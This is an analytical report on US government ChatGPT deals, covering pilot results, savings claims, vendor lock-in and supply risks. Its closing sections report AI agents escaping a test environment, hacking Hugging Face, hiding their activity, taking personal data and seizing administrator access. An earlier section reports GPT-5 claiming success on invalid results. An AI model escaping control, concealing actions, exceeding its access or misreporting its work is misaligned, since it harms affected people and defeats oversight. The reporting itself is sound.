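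The CDC also has a broader estimate. GovCIO Media & Research reports that, according to a June 2025 analysis, the agency's generative AI tools had saved about 41,000 staff hours since February 2024, with a 520% return on investment. Those hours are roughly what 20 full-time employees work in a year. The return depends on how the CDC valued an hour and what staff did with the time. The figures cover generative AI tools in general, so they do not show how much ChatGPT contributed.

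### Tax forms and unclaimed property

OpenAI says Georgia's Department of Revenue cut the time to digitize a tax form from "as much as two weeks" to 15 minutes. It does not explain what digitizing a form involves, how many forms the department digitized this way, or whether the 15 minutes include checking.

"As much as" suggests that OpenAI chose the slowest case for its comparison. Two weeks may also be calendar time, most of it spent waiting for someone to work on the form. ChatGPT made the job 16 times faster if an employee used to spend four hours working on a form, and 320 times faster if the employee worked on it for two full weeks. Checking also matters here, since one wrong field on a tax form could affect thousands of filers.

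Companies in North Carolina are supposed to turn over unclaimed money, such as uncashed paychecks, to the state treasurer, whose staff look for the owners. During a 12-week trial in 2025, the staff used ChatGPT and public information to find businesses that were probably holding such money. In one case they identified 25 fast food franchisees in seconds, a job that would have taken hours of cross-referencing.

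The N.C. Department of State Treasurer (2025) announced in June that the property "could total in the millions of dollars." OpenAI is similarly careful, referring to "potential" unclaimed property that "could be returned to residents." A company still has to confirm that it holds the money and hand it over, and the owner has to claim it. OpenAI made its announcement more than a year after the trial, when some of the money should have arrived, but it didn't say how much had been returned. A comparison of that amount with what the staff normally recover would have been much better evidence.

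### A fusion model in a few hours

Brian Spears, who directs AI work at Livermore, studies a type of fusion in which lasers compress a tiny fuel capsule until its atoms fuse. He wanted to know how the fuel's density should change between the hot center and the cold outer layer for the burn to spread fastest. He describes the project in a section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025).

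Spears asked GPT-5 Pro to build a simplified model in which the fuel does not move. It chose the equations and wrote the code in minutes, while Spears thought the coding alone would have taken him a few working days. He then spent a few hours adjusting the conditions because the simulated fuel either failed to burn or exploded. He called GPT-5 "a bad designer" that returned empty, noisy or invalid results "while claiming that glory had been achieved." When he pointed out a problem, it often offered a sophisticated fix. He warned that users need to be very confident physicists to know when an answer is wrong.

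The claim that ChatGPT turned months into hours is Spears's estimate, given at an event recorded in OpenAI's *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025). Nobody built the same model without AI for comparison. Spears led the modeling side of Livermore's fusion program, so he is well placed to judge, but he is also an enthusiast who wrote up the work with OpenAI staff. At the event he repeated ChatGPT's description of the result as "toy but useful." He would use it as a first guess for the laboratory's detailed and expensive simulations, so OpenAI's word "preliminary" is accurate.

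Fusion researchers elsewhere also see a need for experts. Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, 2026) gave 22 models 250 questions that fusion scientists prepared, with three attempts at each question. The most advanced models scored highest but still made critical physics errors, especially in numerical calculations. The test included GPT-5.4, which is newer than the model Spears used but older than the GPT-6 models that governments can buy now.

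Radha and colleagues used three AI models to grade the answers, and one gave full marks to an answer in which the other two found a critical physics error. Asking a second AI to check the first is therefore not a safe substitute for an expert. Livermore employs people who can catch these errors, but a small agency that uses ChatGPT for work outside its staff's expertise may have no one who can.

### Minnesota's translations

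The most useful comparison is Minnesota's Enterprise Translations Office, where six linguists translate public information for state agencies, mostly into Spanish, Somali and Hmong. ChatGPT writes a first draft and a linguist corrects it.

In Route Fifty's *4 questions to ask before turning to AI for translation services* (2026), state official Katie Lane says that a Spanish or Somali translation now takes about one hour with AI instead of two without it, and a Hmong translation takes two hours instead of four. The comparison comes from an office where people check the AI translations. Route Fifty does not report how the office timed the work, so these may be rough averages.

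The state has also made much larger claims. Minnesota IT Services' *Voice for All* (2024), an award entry, reports that translation turnaround fell from weeks to under 48 hours and costs fell by up to 40%. But the state says the old process took weeks because agencies had to contract with outside translators, and it attributes the savings partly to ending those contracts. Much of the improvement probably came from having an in-house office at all, though ChatGPT let six people handle the volume.

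In OpenAI's *Six linguists, twenty-five agencies, one translation engine* (2026), the office's director, Adam Taha, estimates that the office saves the state $120,000 to $140,000 a month on outside vendors while handling 400 to 600 requests. OpenAI does not mention whether Taha subtracted the linguists' pay. If he did not, and each of the six linguists costs the state $8,000 a month, the net saving is $72,000 to $92,000 a month. If ChatGPT halves the time per translation, the office would need about six more linguists to do the same work without it, so ChatGPT would save roughly $48,000 a month.

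Taha also tested quality by having native speakers compare translations without knowing which ones ChatGPT had produced. They rated its Spanish higher than that of human translators working alone. Hiding the source was a good precaution because some people had objected to the use of AI. But OpenAI doesn't say how many texts or raters were involved, and it describes a test only in Spanish, which has far more written material for a model to learn from than Somali or Hmong. Taha puts ChatGPT's accuracy in Somali at 94% to 95%, up from about 90% before the linguists began giving weekly corrections. An error rate of 5% is still too high for a driver's manual that nobody has reviewed.

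### What the state pilots measured

Pennsylvania and North Carolina ran broader trials, in which employees used ChatGPT Enterprise for whatever office work they chose. OpenAI cited both when it announced the $1 deal in August 2025.

| | Pennsylvania | North Carolina treasurer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One year, to March 2025 | 12 weeks, March to June 2025 |
| Employees who gave feedback | 136 | 36 |
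| Surveys returned | 599 | 38 |
| Had never used ChatGPT | 48% | 37.5% |
| Positive experience | 85% | 85% |
| Estimated time saved per day | 95 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes or more |

The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the state gave accounts to 175 volunteers in 14 agencies and surveyed them every other week for about eight weeks, and again at the end. In the final survey, the volunteers estimated that they used ChatGPT for 35 minutes a day and saved 95 minutes. The state reported an average estimate of 105 minutes saved in an earlier phase with about 50 human resources and technology staff.

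OpenAI presented the result with more certainty than the state did. It wrote that employees "saved an average of about 95 minutes per day on routine tasks." The state said the figure was based on participants' estimates and cautioned that the participants were not a representative sample of its workforce.

Employees also used ChatGPT less than the 85% approval might suggest. About 30% used it consistently for many tasks, while 48% used it only now and then. Another 4% did not use it or had stopped, and the state thinks the true share was higher because people who gave up may have ignored the surveys. Participants had expected to use ChatGPT for six tasks on average but reported using it for about half that many. They most often named writing, brainstorming and summarizing, both as successes and as disappointments. One participant who asked legal questions kept getting court cases that did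 not exist.

Pennsylvania has one countable result. Staff used ChatGPT to help consolidate the 93 policies that its technology suppliers had to follow, which ran to more than 500 pages, into 34. The state gives no estimate of how long that would have taken without ChatGPT.

North Carolina's trial was much smaller. If all 36 employees answered the question, 85% is about 30 people. The N.C. Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that time savings grew from 15–30 minutes a day at first to 30–60 minutes or more by the end, as users became more skilled. But the 36 employees completed 38 surveys, about one each, so the increase may partly reflect who answered at each stage. The speed comparisons also depend on who answered. One employee said ChatGPT compared documents in 20 seconds instead of 20 minutes, while another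 found that the changes it listed were correct but "not always complete."

The treasurer had promised an independent analysis by North Carolina Central University. The university analyzed the data, but the treasurer, OpenAI and the university had planned to write the report together. The report's format closely follows Pennsylvania's, and one participant's comment about making a product "more fitting for the target audience" appears in both. The repeated comment may be left over from a template, but it is a reason to be careful with the report's details.

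In April 2026, the N.C. Department of State Treasurer (2026) announced that it was introducing AI throughout the department. State Treasurer Brad Briner said the trial had shown "up to 10% increased productivity in certain divisions" and that he expected the whole department to match it. This is optimistic, because it treats the best result from some divisions as the norm for all. Ten percent of an eight-hour day is 48 minutes, which is within the range employees had estimated, so the 10% figure may be the same survey result in another form. Still, the department expanded its use of AI after trying it, so it presumably finds it valuable. This is evidence for AI in general more than for ChatGPT, because the department now uses several AI products.

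### What employees' estimates can show

Employees can say which tasks ChatGPT helps with and why they stopped using it, so the two pilots are informative about both. Estimating minutes saved is harder, because employees have to guess how long a task would have taken without ChatGPT. Few people know how long their work took before. One participant in North Carolina said, "Prior to the use of AI, I wasn’t documenting time per task."

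Volunteers are also likely to be more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues, and neither state compared them with similar employees who had no access. The estimates may miss work that ChatGPT creates for others. If an employee writes a memo in half the time but makes it twice as long, the extra reading time for three managers could cancel out the saving.

A state could test this by giving 100 randomly chosen caseworkers access, withholding it from another 100, and comparing how many cases each group closes, how many errors it makes and how long residents wait. If access saves caseworkers 95 minutes a day, about a fifth of their time, the difference should be easy to see.

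The pilots may also understate what ChatGPT can do now. Both ended by June 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Pennsylvania notes that its results include no use of Deep Research.

But even a small time saving can justify the cost. According to Spotlight PA (2025), Pennsylvania paid $108,000 for the pilot's licenses, training and support, or about $617 for each of the 175 employees. If an hour of an employee's time costs the state $40, each person had to save only about 15 hours over a year, or roughly four minutes per working day, to cover that. The pilot would have paid for itself even if participants had overestimated their savings tenfold, provided they used the saved time well.

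At the 2026 agreement's half price, an employee who uses $20 worth of services a month at list price costs the agency $10, which 15 minutes of saved time would cover. A programmer who uses $200 worth costs $100 and needs to save two and a half hours a month. Time spent on training and checking answers raises both thresholds. On current evidence, a government can reasonably give most of its staff accounts, but it should measure results before spending heavily on agents.

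### GSA's $1.4 billion

GSA credits its AI agreements with $1.4 billion in benefits, or about $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million federal employees who gained access. It has not published how it calculated the total.

The $400 is more than twice the $191 a year that GSA gave as ChatGPT's catalog price in 2025. GSA could have reached $400 by multiplying each AI product's list price by the number of people with access to it, whether or not they used it, and counting employees once for each product they had. GSA may have used a more careful method, but "access" is the only measure of use in its announcement.

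OneGov's total reported savings, $1.68 billion in September, have also grown unevenly. GSA's *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year* reported $1.1 billion for the program's first 12 months. Edwards (2026), in *Mike Lynch*, reported an estimate of $1.2 billion on July 17, 2026. By August 13, GSA official Birgit Smeltzer put the total at $1.62 billion, according to Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (2026), an increase of about $420 million, or 35%, in four weeks. Agencies may have placed many new orders as the end of the federal budget year approached, GSA may have changed its method, or the July figure may have been out of date.

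A discount saves money only on things the buyer would have bought anyway. If p is the list price, n the number of users who get the product under the deal, and m the number the agency would have paid for at list price, then

discount from list price = (p × n) − amount paid

money actually saved = (p × m) − amount paid

For example, an agency that pays $1 in total to give 1,000 employees ChatGPT, at a list price of $191 each, gets a discount of $190,999. If it would otherwise have bought 100 subscriptions, it saves $19,099. If it would have bought none, it spends an extra dollar. Employees who would not otherwise have had a subscription still get a tool that may help them, but that benefit does not reduce government spending.

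Many agencies would probably not have paid full price, since GSA made the AI deals for agencies that wanted to try the technology first. If GSA calculated the $1.4 billion from list prices, and agencies would have bought a quarter of what they received, the figure falls to about $350 million. If they would have bought a tenth, it falls to $140 million.

Smeltzer argues that GSA's total may be too low, because some agencies may have used OneGov prices to bargain for discounts on their own contracts. This is plausible, and Washington Technology reports that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services has negotiated technology discounts beyond OneGov. But this does not establish how much of the $1.4 billion agencies would otherwise have spent.

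The savings claim is stronger for software that agencies can't do without. FedScoop reports that the Department of Transportation chose Google Workspace, which includes email and shared documents, under a five-year, $89 million contract. Executives at Google and Carahsoft say OneGov savings made the contract possible. They have an interest in saying so, but the department needed email anyway, so a lower price probably reduces its spending. The amount saved depends on what the department would have paid for another product.

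The 2026 agreement may make savings claims even harder to interpret, because the discount in dollars grows with the bill. If an agency's usage rises from $100,000 to $200,000 a year at list price, its bill and its discount each rise from $50,000 to $100,000. GSA could then report that savings had doubled, even though the agency was spending twice as much.

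## Competing offers and the risks of dependence

Federal agencies that dislike their ChatGPT bill can choose from at least five other discounted AI products, some for less than a dollar, while states and cities have far fewer alternatives. But an agency may find it hard to leave after two years of building its routines around ChatGPT. Depending on one supplier also carries risks unrelated to price. In June 2026 a federal order took two of Anthropic's models off the market for almost three weeks, and in November California sued OpenAI shortly before signing a statewide deal with it.

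### What else governments can buy

The table gives the main offers in late 2026. The xAI, Microsoft and Perplexity terms are the ones GSA listed in May, so a buyer should confirm them.

| Offer | Price | End date | Eligible buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | No license fee; 50% off usage | December 31, 2028 | Federal, state, local and tribal governments |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 40% off usage; no minimum | Not announced | Federal agencies, possibly others |
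| Google (Gemini for Government) | $0.47 per agency | February 28, 2027 | Federal agencies |
| xAI (Grok) | $0.42 per department, agency or bureau | March 14, 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Free for the first year; discounts on other products | Varies by product | Federal agencies |
| Perplexity (Enterprise Pro) | $0.25 per agency | April 30, 2027 | Federal agencies |
| USAi (GSA's own platform) | Platform fee plus usage costs | None | Federal agencies |
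| Anthropic's California deal | 50% off | Not announced | California government bodies |

For now, competitors' nominal prices are far lower than OpenAI's. An agency pays 47 cents in total for Gemini until the end of February. If 1,000 employees each use ChatGPT worth $20 a month at list price, their agency pays $10,000 a month at half price. But FedScoop found a condition on Carahsoft's website requiring agencies to renew Gemini at a per-user price once the promotion ends.

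Agencies also can't plan far ahead on Google's price. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that the deal expired on Sunday, November 15, and that GSA's website showed the new end date two days later. This was the second extension since September. xAI's 18-month offer was the longest OneGov AI agreement when GSA (2025) announced it, but OpenAI's runs for 27 months. Unless the other suppliers extend their nominal prices, OpenAI's discount will outlast them all by at least 20 months.

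Anthropic's offer is the closest to OpenAI's. Anthropic kept its $1 price until the end of October, a month longer than OpenAI did, and then also moved to usage-based pricing. Its discount is smaller, but the two discounts apply to different list prices, and the companies split text into tokens differently. Claude is cheaper for a task if its cost at list prices is more than a sixth below ChatGPT's. In California both companies take 50% off, so whichever product costs less at list prices also costs less after the discount.

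A city outside California has fewer offers to choose from. Wilkinson writes that Anthropic's 40% discount is for federal agencies, while Constantin writes that Anthropic offers it to "US governments", so a city would have to ask whether it qualifies. GSA's public list may not settle such questions, because its details have been wrong or out of date before. In May GSA listed the old ChatGPT offer at $1 per user, and by August it listed the same offer at $1 per agency.

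USAi is GSA's own platform, which gives federal agencies access to several companies' models in one place. An agency using it can change models without moving its staff to a new product, so it depends less on any one supplier. USAi was free until GSA introduced a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", as Will (2026) reported on September 2 in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. GSA did not give the amounts. On September 10, it announced that OpenAI would waive its own platform fee. Agencies now pay a platform fee for USAi, which makes switching easy, but not for ChatGPT, although the difference may be small.

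### The lock-in argument

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law specialist who criticized GSA's draft AI clause, argued against the nominal prices in a March 2026 paper. At $1, she wrote, an agency has little reason to work out what a product will cost over several years. Employees then save projects in it, write instructions that suit one model and get used to how it works. When the promotion ends, leaving means undoing months of habits as well as paying for a replacement. The supplier can charge more because it knows that leaving would be inconvenient.

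Tillipman accepts that the deals may not create much technical lock-in, where a customer's data or software works with only one product, but she thinks behavioral lock-in already exists. At a webinar in August, she said she would "weep" if she had to destroy her Claude account and the projects in it. Taking a tool away may also push employees toward unapproved ones. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organization had not approved.

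The term for the tactic in federal purchasing rules is "buying-in," which means that a supplier bids below its costs and expects to recover the loss through later price increases or follow-on contracts. Tillipman believes the steep discounts have already weakened the government's bargaining power, and she wrote that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal."

ProPublica's *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (2026) describes a precedent. After a series of foreign cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services to the government and offered a free security upgrade. Once agencies had installed the upgrade, switching to a competitor would have been cumbersome and expensive, so they had little choice but to pay the higher subscription fees when the trial ended. A former Microsoft salesperson told ProPublica that the plan succeeded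 beyond what the sales team had imagined. Microsoft said its only goal had been to help the administration strengthen agencies' security.

Ask Sage, a competitor that helps organizations use AI, objected to the deals from the start. In August 2025 it filed formal protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). Nicolas Chaillan, who runs the company and was formerly a chief software officer of the Air Force, argued that the deals broke federal rules on security and pricing and got around competition. Ask Sage had an obvious interest in the outcome, since few companies can compete with a price of $1.

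Switching costs could give a supplier room to raise prices, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an agency has 1,000 employees, and each needs ten hours, at $40 an hour, to learn a rival product and rebuild their work in it. Switching would cost $400,000, or about $16,700 a month over two years, so it would save the agency money only if the rival were cheaper by more than that. If each employee used $20 worth a month and OpenAI ended its half-price discount, the agency would pay an extra $10,000 a month. That is too little to justify switching to a rival that charged the old price, unless the move took each employee less than six hours.

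### How far usage-based pricing answers the argument

GSA says OneGov does not create lock-in. It says agencies choose their own products, and suppliers compete for both OneGov agreements and individual orders. When it announced the 2026 agreement, GSA added that agencies make no spending commitment. Stanton, the acting head of its purchasing service, invited more AI companies to join.

This shows that agencies are allowed to switch, but it doesn't resolve Tillipman's concern that switching is expensive. Competition for individual orders is also less dependable than GSA suggests. Wilkinson links to a report that the Department of Health and Human Services gave Anthropic a sole-source award (one without competing bids).

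The lack of a minimum charge is a better protection against dependence. At $15 per user per month, a second AI assistant for 1,000 employees would cost $180,000 a year even if nobody used it. OpenAI now charges only for use, and if Anthropic's terms also include no fixed fee, an agency can keep accounts with both and pay little for the one it uses less. It can test the two on the same work and move a few tasks at a time. Switching is then much less risky, because employees don't all have to change products on the day a contract ends.

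Rivals have also reacted quickly. Anthropic's discount came less than seven weeks after OpenAI's, and Google has twice extended a price close to zero. A supplier that raised its price sharply would give competitors a chance to win its customers.

Agencies that moved from the $1 deal to the 2026 agreement have already had one price increase. They could have left on September 30 without penalty. Neither GSA nor OpenAI has published the share that stayed, which would be the best available test of the lock-in argument, though some agencies will have stayed because ChatGPT was worth the money.

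Dependence can still grow under usage-based pricing, because OpenAI earns more as agencies give ChatGPT more work. The agreement includes training, which will help employees but also teach them one company's product. Technical lock-in could become more important too. An employee who asks ChatGPT to shorten emails could switch to Claude in an afternoon, but an agency that has built OpenAI's models into its benefits software would have to rewrite the connections, adjust its instructions and test the results before relying on another model.

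Overall, the lock-in argument fits the 2025 offer better than the 2026 agreement. An agency that keeps a second supplier should be able to leave without much difficulty if it uses ChatGPT for ordinary office work. For agents and custom software, the risk of lock-in is about as large as before, and it will grow as agencies build more of them.

### When the discount ends

Nothing GSA or OpenAI has published sets a price for usage after December 31, 2028. If OpenAI went back to its normal terms the next day, the monthly bill for 1,000 users would change as follows, assuming that the $15 fee includes no usage and list prices stay the same:

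| List-price usage per user | December 2028 | January 2029 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1,000 | $17,000 | 17 times |
| $20 | $10,000 | $35,000 | 3.5 times |
| $200 | $100,000 | $215,000 | 2.15 times |

Light users face the largest percentage increase in cost, but they are also the easiest to move to a competing product, and an agency could close accounts that people rarely open. Heavy users face the smallest percentage increase but the largest in dollars, and more of them will have built ChatGPT into their work.

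The return of the license fee also makes leaving more attractive. In the earlier example, the agency's bill would rise by $25,000 a month instead of $10,000, so switching to a rival at the old price would pay off within two years if the switch took each employee less than 15 hours. OpenAI would have good reason to offer such an agency another discount.

The discount's end date is awkward for budgets because it falls three months into the federal budget year and halfway through most states' budget years. Federal agencies normally send their requests to the White House about a year before the budget year begins, so they will have to guess their 2029 ChatGPT costs in the fall of 2027, around the time of GSA's one-year checkpoint. The discount also ends between a presidential election and an inauguration, so GSA may have to negotiate a renewal just as its leadership is about to change.

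Tillipman advised using the time before a renewal "to secure terms and build the capacity to walk away." Both will be easier for a city in 2027 than in December 2028. To secure terms, it could ask for a limit on its 2029 price before it places a large order. To prepare for a possible switch, it could keep its best instructions and templates outside ChatGPT and run a sample of its work through another model once a year.

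### When a model disappears

A supplier can also lose the ability to provide its product. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration describes its system for reviewing new models as voluntary, but the Lawfare analysis concludes that it works like licensing.

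GSA negotiates prices but cannot stop another part of the government from restricting a model. An agency could therefore have a valid half-price order for a model that its supplier is not allowed to provide. States and cities are in an even weaker position because they have no part in the federal decision. A 19-day gap would be a nuisance for someone drafting memos, but a county that used the model to sort applications for emergency housing would need another way to do it the same day.

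Politics can also threaten supply. Anthropic is in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, although Wilkinson reports that its relations with other federal agencies appear solid. According to a FedScoop headline beside Will's report on USAi, a judge had ruled by early September that the administration's attempts to punish and ban the company were unlawful. The ruling suggests that the courts offer some protection, but agencies still spent months uncertain about a product they were using.

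OpenAI has so far been on better terms with the administration, but it can also restrict what its customers do. In a paper on military AI contracts, Tillipman (2026) points out that OpenAI runs its models in the cloud and controls their safety systems. In practice, this may limit the military more than the written restrictions that Anthropic had asked for. ChatGPT's government customers depend on OpenAI in the same way. If OpenAI retires a model or tightens its safeguards, the agency has to adapt.

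A second supplier is the simplest protection, and usage-based pricing makes it cheap. But a second supplier would not help if the government restricted several companies' best models at once. For work that can't stop, an agency needs an older or simpler model that can do the job acceptably, or staff who still know how to do it by hand. The agency could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier can switch it off.

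### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

California's case against OpenAI concerns what the company did while testing its models. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a research environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide what they were doing.

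California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, testing them in a flawed environment, and missing or ignoring signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control.

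The state alleges that this was not an isolated failure. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. Agents took data from Australian government websites, and some reached other organizations' employee records, including names, birth dates and addresses. In one case, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys.

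California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and withheld the full list of incidents. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

The state wants the court to make OpenAI stop the harm, surrender profits, and pay fines of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the fines would total $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They could be much larger if the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a violation. The order to stop the harm could matter more than the money, because it might change how OpenAI tests new models and how soon it can release them.

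OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company faces. The company also points to steps it has taken since the attack, including a technical report. In August it said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) supports the claim that other companies have the same problem. In it, four nonprofits make similar accusations against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. They say AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. News reports they cite trace the last two to Anthropic's models. A government that left OpenAI over the Hugging Face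 attack might therefore find similar failures at its next supplier. But other companies' failures are not evidence against California's specific charges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public.

For a government customer, it matters that the incidents involved research models with safeguards removed. The state acknowledges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, and neither Stanciuc nor Johnson reports that agents reached ChatGPT customers' data. The administrator access is more worrying, because a company that loses control of its own passwords may struggle to protect its customers' information. An agency could reasonably ask OpenAI whether the systems involved were separate from those holding government conversations.

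### Buying from a company while regulating it

California's technology department finalized its agreement with OpenAI about two weeks after the attorney general sued. The state sued despite the prospect of a discount and still went ahead with the purchase. This is weaker evidence of the state's independence than it might seem, because different officials made the two decisions. Voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, whose administration includes the technology department.

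Other states have acted against OpenAI too. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced lawsuits on October 14, two weeks after their governments became eligible for half-price ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that many of the claims resemble those that states recently settled with Meta. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that it was joining a group of 15 states seeking answers about the Hugging Face attack. Pennsylvania's executive branch had spent a year testing ChatGPT and publishing favorable results.

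None of the eight states that sued in October is among the ChatGPT customers described earlier, which is consistent with customers going easier on their supplier. The evidence is thin, because the eight coordinated their suits and share the same lawyers, and any of them may have agencies that use ChatGPT without announcing it. California and Pennsylvania are also evidence against the idea.

The federal government has also acted against a supplier. Its agencies had access to Claude for $1 per user when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market. That case raises the opposite concern, that a government might use its power as a customer and regulator to punish a company it dislikes.

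Suppliers may still gain influence in less visible ways. Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* argues that federal contracts bring companies "political leverage" as well as steady revenue, but this is opinion, and the article gives no example of a regulator backing down. ProPublica's reporting on FedRAMP offers stronger evidence. Over five years, Microsoft wore down the program's reviewers. They eventually authorized one of its cloud products despite serious doubts about its security, partly because they lacked the resources to continue the review. Former employees told ProPublica that FedRAMP is now little more than a rubber stamp. GSA said the program has stronger oversight than before.

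FedRAMP, the program that checks ChatGPT's security, is part of GSA, which also promotes ChatGPT to the government and reports the savings. Private assessors do much of the checking, and the companies they assess pay them. GSA denies that this creates an inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors. No public evidence suggests that anyone eased the review of ChatGPT, but pressure to approve a product will probably grow as more agencies rely on it.

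Lawsuits are also an incomplete measure of a state's willingness to regulate OpenAI, because an attorney general can sue the company without disrupting any state office. A legislature considering a law that might take ChatGPT away from 40,000 state employees would hear objections from state agencies. That conflict has hardly arisen, because most governments don't yet depend on ChatGPT that heavily.

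A government can try to require a supplier to disclose safety incidents as a condition of the contract. Nothing reported about California's agreement suggests that the state did this, even though its attorney general had complained two weeks earlier about getting little information by subpoena. But a government's rights depend on who holds the contract, which rules govern it and how the model reaches its users, according to a Lawfare article on military AI. A disclosure clause in California's contract would bind OpenAI only toward California, and if a state bought through a reseller, its clause might not bind OpenAI at all.
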